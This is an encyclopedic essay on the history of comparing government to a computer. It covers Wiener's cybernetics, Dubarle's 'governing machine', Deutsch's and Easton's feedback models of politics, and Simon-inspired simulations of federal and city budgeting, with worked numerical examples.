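# Government as a Computer: Cybernetics, Systems Analysis and the Modelling of Policy

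## What does it mean to describe a government as a computer?

To describe a government as a computer is to say that it takes in information, processes it by rules and puts out decisions. Scholars and officials took up the analogy from the late 1940s, when electronic computers were new and engineers had come out of the Second World War with a working theory of machines that correct their own errors. Over the next decades they based theories of politics on it, built simulations of voters, cities and international crises, and tried to reorganise parts of government around it. Much of the vocabulary came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in a 1948 book. Fenwick McKelvey, in *SimPolitics* (2026), a history of the American attempts, finds it strange that the comparison came to seem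 routine, since people have regarded politics as distinctly human in almost every other way.

### Feedback, information, programs and models

Feedback is information about the results of an action that returns to the actor and alters the next action. The usual example is a thermostat. Someone sets a desired temperature, and the thermostat measures the actual one and turns the heating up or down according to the difference. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) discussed the thermostat alongside the governor of a steam engine, in which two spinning balls rise as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve. Engineers call this feedback negative because the correction opposes what the system is already doing.

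Feedback can make a machine's output depend less on its load. Suppose a motor multiplies its input by A, and a device subtracts λ times the output from the command X before the command reaches the motor. The output is then AX/(1 + λA). When λA is large, this is roughly X/λ, so a change in A caused by a heavier or lighter load has little effect. But corrections that are too strong or too late can make a system unstable. Wiener's simplest case is a pure delay, where each disturbance returns after a fixed time, reversed and multiplied by λ. With λ at 0.5, a disturbance of 2 returns as −1, then as 0.5, and dies away. With λ at 1.5, it returns as −3, then 4.5, then −6.75, and keeps growing. A government that reacts hard to old figures can likewise make things worse, even though it is correcting itself by feedback as a thermostat does.

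Wiener and the engineer Claude Shannon used "information" to mean a choice among alternatives. The unit is one decision between two equally probable possibilities, so a message that picks out one of eight equally likely candidates carries three units, because halving the list three times leaves one name. A message that could only have read one way carries no information. The amount does not depend on the message's subject, so the result of a coin toss carries as much information as the result of a referendum in which both outcomes are equally likely.

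A program is a sequence of instructions that a machine carries out without help. In 1940 Wiener sent the engineer Vannevar Bush a list of requirements for a fast computing machine. The machine should hold the whole sequence of operations, including any logical decisions, so that nobody had to intervene between the data and the result, and it should have a store that it could write, read and erase quickly. In a stored-program computer, the instructions themselves are kept in that store, so operators can give the machine a new task by loading new instructions instead of rewiring it. According to the philosopher Mathieu Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010), the first such computer, a prototype at Manchester, probably first ran in June 1948. In a government, statutes and procedures serve as the instructions and files as the memory, and the same staff can administer a new law when one is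 passed.

A model is an object or a set of equations that stands for something else, and a simulation runs the model step by step to see how that thing might behave. Wiener encountered the idea while working on anti-aircraft guns during the war. A shell takes time to arrive, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be. Wiener proposed to calculate that position from the aircraft's past course. Before anyone built a device to do this, he and Samuel Caldwell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried the mathematics on Bush's differential analyzer, a calculating machine that served as a ready-made model of the gun apparatus.

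### Steersmen, artificial men and clocks

People compared governments with machines and pilots long before there were computers. In the *Republic*, Plato likened ruling a city to steering a ship. The Greek word for steersman, *kybernetes*, passed into Latin as *gubernator* and from there into English as "governor". Wiener derived "cybernetics" from the Greek word, partly in honour of an 1868 paper on engine governors by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. According to Triclot, Wiener did not know that the French physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used *cybernétique* for the science of government in an 1834 classification of the sciences. Dorofeev and Trokhimchuck (2022), in *Computer sciences and synthesis*, add that the Polish philosopher Bronisław Trentowski used the word in 1843 for the art of governing a nation.

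Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an artificial man, with sovereignty for a soul, magistrates for joints, and reward and punishment for nerves. He also compared living bodies to watches driven by springs and wheels, so his state was a machine modelled on a body that was itself a kind of machine. Wiener cited Hobbes's Man-State as an early example of an organisation whose parts are smaller organisations.

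In *Authority, Liberty and Automatic Machinery in Early Modern Europe* (1986), the historian of technology Otto Mayr traced mechanical images of government through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. He found that writers on the European continent favoured the clock, in which one source of power drives every wheel along a course fixed by the maker. This image suited defenders of strong monarchy. British writers came to prefer scales and balances, in which opposing forces settle the outcome without anyone commanding it. Mayr connected this preference with the British readiness to build self-regulating devices. The link is suggestive, but the likeness between the writing and the devices cannot show which way the influence ran.

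To describe a government as a computer is to picture it as a machine that receives information, stores it and acts according to what that information contains. Earlier images of government as a clock or a pair of scales lacked this combination, since a clock takes in no information about its surroundings and scales respond to weight without following a rule.

### Wiener's doubts

The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead were part of a group that met regularly in New York from 1946 to discuss feedback. They urged Wiener to give much of his energy to the social side of cybernetics because of the state of the world. He accepted their premise, and wrote that communication holds a society together and that circular feedback processes play an important part in it. But he did not believe that much of practical use would follow, for two main reasons.

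One problem was that the data covered too short a period. Wiener's gun predictor relied on statistics from many similar flights, and forecasts of that type need long records made under roughly constant conditions, which social data do not provide. Wiener saw little use in combining steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, or rubber production figures from before and after the growth of the car industry. Adding more years to such a series does not improve it, just as a wide lens of uneven glass resolves no more detail than a small one.

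Wiener's other reason was that observers disturb what they observe. Astronomers cannot move the stars, and physicists can ignore what one molecule does, but an economist who studies the stock market is likely to upset it, and an anthropologist changes the village he studies. Wiener concluded that results in the social sciences would never be accurate to more than "a very few decimal places", and that much would have to be left to the narrative methods of historians.

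The two objections are stronger in some settings than in others. Short runs of data are a serious problem for anyone forecasting wars or whole economies, but a much smaller one for an office that handles thousands of similar claims a year under the same law. Disturbance by the observer matters most where people learn of the forecast and gain by acting on it.

In the first cybernetic account of the state, Wiener also argued that feedback worked badly in modern societies, and he called the state "stupider than most of its components". He was struck by how little homeostasis these societies had, meaning the upkeep of a steady state by feedback, as when the body holds its temperature. He thought free markets did not supply it, drawing on the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which many players form coalitions, betray them and form others without ever settling. He thought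 villages did better, because neighbours could see one another's conduct and nobody could escape public opinion. In large societies the rich could escape it, and they owned the newspapers and radio stations that would have had to carry any correction.

### The governing machine

*Cybernetics* was published in Paris and the United States in October 1948 and went through five printings in six months. On 28 December, the Paris newspaper Le Monde printed one of the earliest reviews for general readers, by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic. His headline described a step "towards the governing machine". *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to computerisation, reprints the full review.

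Dubarle began with devices that existed or seemed close: machines to read print aloud to the blind, sort bibliographies, predict the path of an aircraft, run a postal cheque office and play chess. All of them gathered information and turned it into knowledge or decisions. He asked why a machine could not also collect figures on production and markets and calculate the most probable course of events, or why an apparatus of state could not cover the whole system of political decisions, for one country or for the planet. He took the aircraft predictor as proof that a machine could forecast under uncertainty, and the chess machine as proof that it could find the best available move. Government, he argued, resembled a game in von Neumann's sense, with many players and loosely defined rules. A state with the machine would be the shrewdest player in every game and the only one to coordinate all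 the others. It could make everyone else choose between ruin and cooperation with the plan, without ever resorting to violence.

Neither of Dubarle's proofs was strong. In the book he was reviewing, Wiener had reported that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building special apparatus to predict curved flight. The chess-playing machine Wiener sketched would look two or three moves ahead and almost certainly lose to a careful opponent. Chess also has fixed rules. Triclot adds that Dubarle quickly saw that the new machines processed information and did more than calculate, but largely missed the idea of a universal machine that can take on any task by changing its program. He imagined something closer to an enormous punched-card office.

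Dubarle himself identified the most serious difficulty, which is that in human affairs the rules change during the game, partly because the players react to each result. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. He could think of only two conditions that would keep the machine's forecasts stable. Either most players stay ignorant while skilled players exploit their ignorance and perhaps prolong it, or people agree to leave their decisions to a privileged few. Dubarle wrote that Hobbes's Leviathan was a pleasantry compared with the state this implied. Triclot records that by September 1950 Dubarle was calmer and assured readers of the journal Esprit that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist.

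Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), a book for general readers, and translated much of Dubarle's article there. In the French, the machine takes account of average psychology and of the *mesures* that one can take at a given moment, which Triclot understands as the government's own policies. Wiener translated the phrase as quantities that can be measured. Dubarle's machine was meant to work out the effects of what the state might do, but the translation makes it look more like a device for recording existing conditions.

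Wiener feared that some people would use such machines to tighten their hold on everyone else. He did not expect a machine to take over by itself, because he thought it far too crude to cope with the range of things that people might do. He also feared that political leaders, even without such a machine, would govern by techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if they had been designed mechanically. He believed that this had already begun. On both sides of the Cold War he saw a kind of governing machine, made up of a mechanical technique derived from game theory and a machine-like group of men who used it to make policy. To him, offices, armies and corporations that use people as cogs were also machines, made of flesh and blood, and he warned that they would give the wrong answers to anyone who asked the wrong questions.

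That reply moves the argument from what the machine can do to who owns it and what they want from it, but leaves open whether the machine would work. A ruler with a bad forecasting machine may do as much harm as one with a good machine if enough officials believe the forecasts.

### Description, model and design

People who compare a government with a computer may be describing it, modelling it or proposing to rebuild it.

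As a description, the analogy is a claim about how institutions already work. Wiener gives an example from the navy, where a subordinate repeats each order back to his superior to show that he has heard and understood it. In a railway signal tower, indicators likewise show the signalman whether the switches have moved. The political scientist Karl Deutsch later described whole governments in this way. Such descriptions can be true but uninformative. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996), objects that control works by different mechanisms in animals, machines and societies, and that the likeness holds only for very general points, such as the need for a channel to carry information. In 2021 he called this a little harsh, because he no longer believed that people already applied those general points wherever they were useful.

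When the analogy is used as a model, it can be run. McKelvey describes efforts to represent American voters in computer systems, and even as computer systems, to predict how a person would vote. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, used models to compare courses of action. Unlike a description, a model needs a number for each quantity, a rule for each change and a starting point.

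The analogy can be a design for how government ought to be built. Dubarle's machine is an imaginary example, and Chile's Project Cybersyn of the early 1970s, a network for managing state-owned industry, is a real one.

Success in one of these does not imply success in the others. Wiener accepted the description but doubted the model. His position was consistent, because a society can run on feedback and still leave too short a record for anyone to estimate how strong the feedback is or how long it takes. A model can also succeed where the description is false. The gun predictor extrapolated an aircraft's path from the statistics of earlier paths, without modelling how the pilot made decisions. Similarly, a program's correct election forecast is not evidence that voters think like programs, and a failed forecast, such as Gallup's in 1948, does not refute the view that parties respond to feedback.

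A good model does not justify a design. Even if a model perfectly forecast the results of each policy, somebody would still have to choose among them. Wiener complained that his countrymen had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", by which he meant a grasp of what their purposes should be. A design can also go ahead on a poor description. Officials who reorganise an office so that every clerk follows fixed rules make it more like a computer, whatever it was like before, so describing it as one becomes more accurate.

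An early French computer applied the analogy in the opposite direction, using an office as the model for a machine, and the design failed. Louis Couffignal, who led the state laboratory for mechanical calculation, returned from a tour of American computer projects convinced that their builders were on the wrong track. He modelled his own machine on a bureau of human calculators. It worked on several parts of a job at once and wrote intermediate results to tape, roughly as such bureaus had done for years. Triclot notes that it had no large memory, no stored program and no conditional branching, which is the ability to choose the next instruction according to the last result. The project stopped in 1952.

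## How did political scientists describe government as a control system?

In the 1950s and 1960s, the political scientists Karl Deutsch and David Easton based general theories of politics on feedback and information. Deutsch treated governing as steering and asked why some governments stop correcting their course. Easton described politics as a system that turns demands and support into binding decisions, and asked how such systems last.

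### Government as steering

Deutsch grew up in a German-speaking family in Prague and left for the United States in 1938. He later taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Wiener had an office down the hall. Taylor and Russett (2020) write in *Karl W. Deutsch* that Wiener came to the Deutsch home every Sunday and that Deutsch's work on cybernetics owed much to these conversations. Deutsch published his main theoretical book, *The Nerves of Government*, in 1963, after moving to Yale.

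Deutsch complained that models of politics still rested on experiences and devices already known by 1850, as Benjamin Seibel recounts in *Berechnendes Regieren* (2012). In the mechanical model, society resembles a clock. Its parts never change, and it has no history, because the same push always produces the same motion. In the organic model, society grows and ages like a living body, but each organ keeps its function and growth stops at maturity, so the society cannot reorganise itself on purpose. Deutsch wanted a model that had a memory and could rearrange its own parts, and he thought machines built on feedback supplied one.

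He drew government as a loop. Receptors collect information about the outside world, and filters select what goes on to a decision centre. The centre compares this information with selected memories of earlier events and of what worked, then issues instructions. The results return to the receptors as new information. To reach a goal, the system needs a drive, which is an inner imbalance that reaching the goal would reduce. It also needs feedback on its distance from the goal and the freedom to change course.

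Unlike a thermostat's setting, a government's goals can drift as its leaders or the population's culture change, and the government can also replace its goals outright. Deutsch used "learning or innovating capacity" to mean how likely a society was to make such a change without destroying itself. He thought this capacity depended on uncommitted resources, such as staff and money not already assigned to another purpose.

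### Load, lag, gain and lead

The most exact part of the theory is a set of four quantities, which Sonja Powell's *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (1985) later made the centre of a planned model of the US Congress. Load is the extent and speed of the changes a government has to cope with. Lag is the time between receiving information about the target and acting on it. Gain is how much each corrective step changes behaviour. Lead is the distance between the target's last reported position and the position the government accurately predicts, like the distance by which a gunner aims ahead of an aircraft.

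Deutsch held that the chances of success always fall as load and lag rise, and always improve as lead increases. More gain helps up to a point, after which it may do harm. The claim about lead is partly true by definition, since only accurate predictions count as lead.

He used the four quantities to ask questions about actual governments. How long do policymakers take to notice a new situation, and how much longer to decide? How much delay does wider consultation add? How long do citizens take to change their habits after an order reaches them? Do governments improve their lead by setting up planning boards and intelligence organisations?

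A small example, which is not Deutsch's own, shows how lag and gain act together. Suppose a housing ministry wants to close a shortage, but its figures are always one period old. Let e(t) be the gap in period t, in thousands of homes, with a minus sign for a surplus. In each period the ministry corrects by g times the gap in its latest figures:

e(t+1) = e(t) − g × e(t−1)

The gap has stood at 10 for two periods when the ministry starts work.

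| Period | g = 0.2 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | −10 | −14 |
| 4 | 4.4 | −2.5 | −10 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | −2.5 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 2.3 | −1.3 | 10 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 0 | 10 | 12.9 |

With g at 0.2 the shortage fades. With g at 1 the ministry removes the whole shortage in one step, but its latest figure still shows a shortage of 10,000, so it adds another 10,000 homes that nobody needs. When the surplus appears in the figures, the ministry cuts back too far and creates a new shortage, and the cycle repeats every six periods. If g is above 1, the swings grow. With up-to-date figures, a g of 1 would close the gap at once, and the swings would grow only if g exceeded 2. One period of delay lowers that limit to 1, and two periods lower it to about 0.62.

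The same rule can include the other two quantities, load and lead. If a load also adds 1 to the shortage every period, the gap never closes. It settles at 5 when g is 0.2 and at 2 when g is 0.5, so a cautious ministry has a larger permanent shortage. A lead, here an accurate forecast of the present gap, would cancel the delay and let the ministry act strongly without overshooting.

Slow institutions may therefore be safer than they look, provided that they also make small corrections. Powell cites John Platt's argument that the framers of the US Constitution consciously designed its checks and balances as stabilising feedbacks. Consultation lengthens the lag, as Deutsch noted, but it may also reduce the gain, so it could make government more or less stable.

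Deutsch applied the idea of load to the unification of countries. A merger gives the common government more transactions to handle, and if its capabilities do not keep up, the partners may become frustrated and hostile. In the mid-1960s he and his colleagues interviewed French and West German leaders and studied opinion polls and the press. According to *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch* (Merritt, Russett and Dahl, 2001), they found that people expected more from a united Europe than the existing foundations could support, and Deutsch advised against further immediate steps. Expectations and foundations cannot be measured in a common unit, so this finding must have rested largely on judgement.

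### Power and the refusal to learn

Deutsch described power, in a narrow sense, as being able to talk instead of listen, and as "the ability to afford not to learn". A strong government can make others adjust to it, so it can keep goals and habits that no longer suit its situation. This is convenient in the short run, but a government that seldom has to adjust may lose its sensitivity to its surroundings. Taylor and Russett report that Deutsch used to say the Soviet Union was "all mouth and no ear". He also suggested that the great empires of the past had perhaps perished from too much power rather than too little.

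On this account, governments close themselves off by misjudging what their information is worth. They may value memories above current reports, messages from inside the organisation above those from outside, or the present above the future. Hayward Alker notes in *The Power of Networks* that Deutsch defined extreme nationalism in a similar way, treating an ideology as extreme to the extent that the messages it favours override urgent and relevant messages from reality. Wiener had called the state stupider than most of its components, and Deutsch wrote that Leviathan might be more slow-witted than its components, even though it could see further.

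Deutsch thought that one could write the history of revolutions as a history of overthrown governments that were poorly informed about their own countries, citing France in 1789. After any revolution, a historian can find warnings that the rulers ignored, but a fair test would also have to include warnings that proved false and rulers who ignored good advice and survived. Some governments also fall even though they know what is wrong. Louis XVI's ministers knew that the crown was close to bankruptcy and proposed new taxes, but the privileged orders blocked them.

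The word "relevant" also raises a difficulty. Deutsch based much of his hope for an exact science of politics on Shannon's measure of information, but that measure does not depend on what a message is about. To find out whether a government has shut out urgent and relevant messages, someone has to read them and decide which ones mattered.

### Easton's political system

Easton, who taught at the University of Chicago, wanted a general theory that would apply to any country. He proposed the idea in a 1953 book, sketched the model in the article *An Approach to the Analysis of Political Systems* (Easton, 1957) and worked it out in two books in 1965. In the article, he called the model "a mere orientation" and doubted that much in social science outside economics deserved to be called theory. He credited a seminar at the University of Michigan's Mental Health Research Institute with enriching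 his ideas about systems. Deutsch worked at the same institute for forty days a year from 1961.

Easton defined the political system as the set of interactions that authoritatively allocate values for a society. He used "values" to mean valued things, whether tangible, like wealth, or intangible, like the observance of a religious rule. An allocation is authoritative when the people it affects consider themselves bound by it, which distinguishes a tax from a purchase.

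Two kinds of input enter the system: demands and support. Suppose farmers suffer a drought. Their wish for water is a want, which becomes a demand when they call on the authorities to act. Gatekeepers, such as a farmers' union or a political party, decide which wants go forward and combine hundreds of complaints into a few proposals. Without them, the authorities would face more demands than they could handle. The authorities then convert some of the demands into outputs, such as a law that rations river water. The farmers react to the law's effects, and news of their reaction returns to the authorities as feedback, which may lead them to amend the law.

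Support can be specific or diffuse. Specific support is a response to particular outputs, as when farmers back the minister who got them the water. Diffuse support is goodwill that does not depend on any recent decision, so it can sustain a system through a run of bad ones. People can also support the authorities in office, the regime (the institutions and rules), or the political community that lives under them. A voter can despise a government and still want to keep the constitution. Easton thought that much of this attachment formed early in life, and with two Chicago colleagues he began a questionnaire study of the political attitudes of children and adolescents.

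Deutsch and Easton both used feedback, but for different purposes. For Deutsch, feedback shows how far a government is from its goal, and a government fails when it stops taking in this information. In Easton's model, the authorities use feedback to learn how people have reacted to their outputs, so that they can keep enough support, and a system fails when it can no longer make decisions that most people accept. Easton's model looks more like a computer, with inputs, processing and outputs, but he left the processing largely unspecified. Herbert Simon's work on decision-making in organisations dealt more closely with how officials get from a demand to a decision.

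The model became standard in textbooks. Gabriel Almond and a co-author built a version of it into a widely used book on comparative politics in 1966, and Easton later observed that by the 1970s the idea of a political system was so common that it drew little comment. It probably helped that the model fits on one page as a box with arrows, requires no mathematics, and has parts that can each become a chapter. It also let students of comparative politics describe a parliamentary democracy, a one-party state and a society without formal government under the same headings, at a time when dozens of former colonies were becoming independent.

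### What Easton's critics found

Peter Leslie (1972), in *General Theory in Political Science*, found that some of Easton's definitions were inconsistent. Easton used "stress" to mean pressure that threatens a system's survival. On one page of *A Systems Analysis of Political Life*, he wrote that demands could cause stress directly as well as by eroding support, but he contradicted this on the next page. Leslie kept the version he found logically defensible, in which stress is the same thing as too little support. In that version, demands cause stress only if they reduce support, so one of the system's two kinds of input has no independent effect. Easton's book fits this reading, since about a fifth of its 500 pages deal with demands and three-fifths with support.

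Leslie also questioned how one would recognise a system in trouble. Easton relied on two essential variables, the making of authoritative allocations and how often people comply with them. But if citizens ignore a law and officials look the other way, compliance may fall without any use of force or any crisis. Leslie treated such cases as a reduction in the range of things the system governs, and preferred to look at how often violence and coercion occur. High compliance is also ambiguous, because frightened people obey too, as Easton acknowledged in a 1975 article.

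Other critics charged that the model favoured stability. Easton answered that by "persistence" he meant continued existence, which allows for change. But by that definition almost any country's political system persists through almost anything, which leaves the theory little to explain. The French system, for example, persisted when the Fifth Republic replaced the Fourth in 1958, because France still had a government that made binding decisions. If persistence instead means the survival of one regime, the theory has something to explain, but it is again open to the charge of favouring stability.

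Jan-Erik Lane, in *The systems model and political science*, traced much of the difficulty with Easton's model to this point. He found it unclear in what sense political systems are stable, what persistence is and what causes it. He also observed that almost anything in society fits the standard definition of a system as a set of objects with relations between them. Henrik Bang (1982), in *Nothing but Survival?*, defended Easton and argued that critics saw the model as one-dimensional because they had misunderstood it. The charge of favouring stability applies less to Deutsch, who wanted political systems to grow and to become better at changing their goals.

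Critics also complained that the model hid who held power. Its diagram shows every demand as an arrow, whether it comes from a bank or a group of tenants. Researchers can use Easton's terms to study inequality by finding out who the gatekeepers are and whose wants they turn away, but the model does not require them to do so.

### The return of the state

From the late 1960s Marxist writers, above all Ralph Miliband and Nicos Poulantzas, put the question of power at the centre of political analysis and revived the concept of the state, which Easton had hoped to retire. By 1981 the American Political Science Association had made the state the theme of its annual meeting. That year the editor of the journal *Political Theory* asked Easton to assess the prospects of systems analysis, by which Easton meant his own theory of politics, not the costing method of the same name. Easton (1981) devoted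 most of his reply, *The Political System Besieged by the State*, to attacking the concept of the state.

He wrote that he had adopted "political system" in the 1950s to escape the ambiguity of "state", for which scholars had counted about 150 definitions by 1931. He attributed the revival of "state" to a new interest in Marxism, a conservative longing for strong authority, economic liberals' wish for something to blame, and policy analysts' need for a short name for whoever makes policy. He thought that a word that suited all of these groups could not be precise.

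To prove the point, Easton examined Poulantzas, whom he considered the most serious theorist of the state. Poulantzas denied that the state was the machinery of government, a tool of one class, or an actor with a will. He defined it as institutionalised political power, but then explained "political" as struggle over the political structures of the state, which is circular. Later he called the state the material condensation of a relationship of forces among classes. Easton could make sense of this only as the machinery of government, which Poulantzas had ruled out. So on Easton's reading, "the state" either referred to nothing identifiable or was another name for what he called the authorities.

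Easton added that his opponents were already using his ideas. Miliband, for example, listed the institutions that make up the state, such as the government, the army, the courts and parliament, and placed them inside a wider political system that also included parties and pressure groups. Easton concluded that Marxists could give up the concept of the state and keep class struggle.

Easton also conceded that the revival of the state was a necessary challenge to ideological presuppositions that conventional social research had too long denied. This denial had led researchers to neglect social, sexual and racial equality, the concentration of power and the structural limits to change. The critics had said much the same. Easton maintained that systems analysis could take up these subjects, but he did not show how.

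His case against Poulantzas's definitions is convincing, but it does not make the concept of a "system" any clearer. Miliband's list is plainer than Poulantzas's definitions, even if its boundaries are vague, and Lane found "system" vague as well. Most political scientists were turning to other approaches anyway. Leslie Green's *Support for the System* (1985) described systems theory as having almost no supporters left in the discipline. The economic models of the rational choice school, which explain politics by the choices of individuals, had replaced it as a guide to research.

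### From steering to data

Deutsch believed that researchers could in principle measure political processes and describe them mathematically, so his theory faced a more practical test. He described theories that nobody checked against facts as "firmly planted in mid-air".

Deutsch and Wiener once tried to write such equations together. Among Deutsch's papers at Harvard, Alker found an unfinished 15-page file on how two nations respond to each other's policies. It contains five pages of matrix equations but far too little data to estimate them. Wiener had expected social scientists to face this shortage.

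Deutsch responded by collecting data. In a 1960 article he proposed large data banks for testing theories of political development and of war and peace. He then set up the Yale Political Data Program with Harold Lasswell and two younger colleagues. In 1964 the group published the *World Handbook of Political and Social Indicators* and shared its data in machine-readable form. Merritt and colleagues, two of whom had worked with Deutsch on the project, say that applying cybernetics to politics had made the need for impersonal, quantitative data "crystal clear".

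Deutsch used the ratio of a country's internal to its external communications as a sign of how far it had closed itself off. In a 1961 model of nationalism, he compared the rate at which people left traditional ways of life and entered wider networks of communication, between 0.5 and 3 percent a year, with the rate at which such people adopted the dominant language and culture, about 0.25 percent. If the first rate stays well above the second, a country gains citizens who are active in public life but do not feel part of the nation. But counts of letters, trade and language speakers did not measure how many weeks a cabinet took to notice a crisis or how far its orders changed what officials did, so Deutsch had much better evidence about societies than about the lag and gain of their governments. From 1976 he worked in Berlin, where he started GLOBUS, a computer model of world politics.

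Better data would not have settled what governments should aim at. In West Germany, Karl Steinbuch and others tried to develop and popularise Deutsch's theory, but politicians of the 1970s took little notice. Seibel thinks that most of the designs failed because people did not agree on what happiness or prosperity was, so nobody could enter either as a target. The housing example avoids this problem by assuming that everyone wants a gap of zero. The only norm that Seibel finds in the theory is to preserve and extend the capacity to learn. That norm is a reason to avoid censorship and to avoid committing every resource in advance, but it does not determine who should get the houses.

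### A model of Congress

In 1985 Powell presented a paper in Keystone, Colorado, on turning Deutsch's theory into a working model of the US Congress. She chose system dynamics, Jay Forrester's method of modelling a system as stocks, flows and feedback loops. She wanted to track learning capacity over time. She hypothesized that Congress's ability to invent and carry out suitable policies depends on how well it can combine information into new patterns and whether it has uncommitted resources to act on what it finds.

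Powell produced a diagram of causal arrows and a table of more than forty parameters, including the propensity to invent, the death of memory, steering capacity and the value placed on internal messages relative to external ones. A system dynamics model needs a unit and a starting value for every stock and an equation for every flow. A modeller would have to decide, for example, what counts as one "inner recombination" of knowledge, and how many more Congress would make if it hired a hundred extra staff. Powell gave no equations or data and did not report running a simulation. She listed load, lag, gain and lead as factors that a more detailed diagram would include, and ended with Deutsch's questions about these factors, which she did not answer.

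She called the paper an initial effort, and one unfinished attempt does not prove that the model could not be completed. But she was well placed to try. She admired the theory and believed that Deutsch's examples pointed to clear ways of quantifying it. Her method was designed for feedback loops, and its users were often willing to proceed with little measured data. Yet more than twenty years after *The Nerves of Government*, she could take from the book a list of variables and the direction of some of the links between them, but no magnitudes. She also avoided the problem of disagreement over goals by giving Congress a single purpose, to invent new policies to meet new conditions. Members of any party could accept this purpose because it does not specify what the policies should achieve.

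## Do governments make decisions the way a program runs?

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, thought that much of what officials do could be written out as a program. His thinking began with a budget puzzle in 1935, when he was a student studying Milwaukee's playgrounds. One organisation maintained the grounds and another supplied the play leaders. He had learned in economics that administrators should shift money between the two until the last dollar did equal good in each. They didn't do this, and couldn't have, because nobody knew how much good a dollar did in either place.

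Simon later called this condition bounded rationality: people and organisations decide with limited information, time and computing power. They look at options one after another and take the first that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. An optimiser would work out the consequences of every option and take the best. Suppose a health department wants a clinic site that costs under $2 million and lies within twenty minutes of most patients. If the third site meets both conditions, officials stop searching, even though the seventh would have cost half as much. If no site meets them, officials lower their standard.

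### Performance programs

In *Organizations* (1958), Simon and James March described how offices avoid most of this searching. Officials rely on what the book calls performance programs, which are sets of activities triggered by a particular signal. An alarm sends a fire crew to its engine, and an applicant's arrival at a welfare office leads to an interview and an eligibility check. In the book's stockroom example, whenever a clerk takes material out, he checks whether the remainder has fallen below a fixed reserve. If it has, he looks up the sales forecast, puts it into a formula and orders the resulting quantity. The order varies with the forecast, so a fixed program can still produce different actions.

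Simon meant the comparison seriously. By 1956 he, Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw had designed the Logic Theorist, a computer program that proved theorems using rules of thumb instead of trying every possibility, and he came to treat such programs as theories of human thinking. Applied to government, the idea offered an account of how demands become decisions, which Easton had left vague. It was also easier to test than Easton's theory, because if officials follow a program, an outsider who knows the program and its inputs should be able to reproduce their decisions.

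Budgets were the obvious place to try, because they turn decisions into numbers every year. (Program budgeting, despite its name, is a reform that groups spending by objective, and not a theory of routines.)

### Two equations for the federal budget

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had interviewed federal budget officials and found that they rarely reviewed an agency's spending from scratch. They took last year's amount as a base and argued about the increase. With Otto Davis and Michael Dempster, he put this into equations in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966). Let x(t) be an agency's request for year t and y(t) the amount Congress appropriates. The simplest pair of rules is:

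x(t) = b × y(t−1) + e(t)

y(t) = a × x(t) + u(t)

The agency asks for a fixed multiple, b, of its last appropriation, Congress grants a fixed fraction, a, of the request, and e and u stand for all other influences that year. If an agency received $100 million last year, with b at 1.10 and a at 0.95, it asks for $110 million and gets $104.5 million. The next year it asks for $114.95 million and gets about $109.2 million. The appropriation grows 4.5 percent a year and doubles in about sixteen years.

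In another version, the agency also reacts to getting less than it asked for, here $5.5 million less. An agency that takes the cut as a warning might subtract half the shortfall from its next request and ask for $112.2 million. One that pads its request against the next cut might add half and ask for $117.7 million.

Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky fitted several such rules to 56 non-defence agencies for 1947 to 1963 and kept the best-fitting one for each agency. For most agencies, the correlation between the figures the rule produced and the actual figures was above 0.9. Some agencies' coefficients shifted during the period, often in the first years of the Eisenhower administration, so a change of government could change the program as well as its inputs.

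But a fit this close is easy to get. If a budget starts at 100 and rises by 10 every second year for sixteen years, the rule "last year plus 5" is wrong about the change every year, yet it accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in the budget's level. Government budgets mostly grew after the war, so almost any rule that starts from last year's figure will correlate strongly with this year's. John Wanat made a similar criticism in 1974. In 1973, Peter Natchez and Irvin Bupp found that programs inside the Atomic Energy Commission rose and fell sharply while the agency's total looked stable. The equations may describe how Congress treated an agency's total without describing how anyone chose what to spend it on.

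### A city budget as a computer program

John Crecine, who trained at Carnegie Tech, where Simon taught, wrote the theory as a computer program. *A Computer Simulation Model of Municipal Budgeting* (1967) applied it to Cleveland, Detroit and Pittsburgh, and his book *Governmental Problem-Solving* followed in 1969. The program has three stages, one each for the departments, the mayor's office and the council.

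1. The mayor's office sends out forms and a letter that hints at how tight money will be. Each department starts from its current appropriation and adjusts it for recent trends and the tone of the letter.
2. The mayor's office compares the total of the requests with its revenue forecast, because the city has to balance its budget. If requests exceed revenue, it cuts them according to fixed priorities. If money is left over, it hands out the surplus in a set order, with pay near the top.
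3. The council, which has little time or staff, receives a budget that already balances and changes little.

If departments request $104 million and forecast revenue is $100 million, the mayor must find $4 million of cuts, and the program contains no step for deciding whether the city needs more police or more parks. Crecine concluded that outside political pressure had little direct effect on a department's share in any one year. Demands are prominent in Easton's diagram but hardly appear in Crecine's model. *A Process Model of Budgeting in a Public School System*, Donald Gerwin's 1969 simulation of a large urban school district, follows much the same sequence. It settles departmental requests, a general pay rise and new debt payments, compares the total with forecast revenue, and then removes a deficit or distributes a surplus.

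Crecine's report, *A Computer Simulation Model of Municipal Resource Allocation*, compared the simulation with naive models, a necessary check after the trouble with correlations. It also used the gaps between simulated and actual budgets to look for decisions that no routine had produced. In *A Positive Model of Expenditure Growth*, Thompson, Hand and Dothan judge that Crecine's model, as John Padgett later formalised it, explains the spending of individual programs and agencies very accurately.

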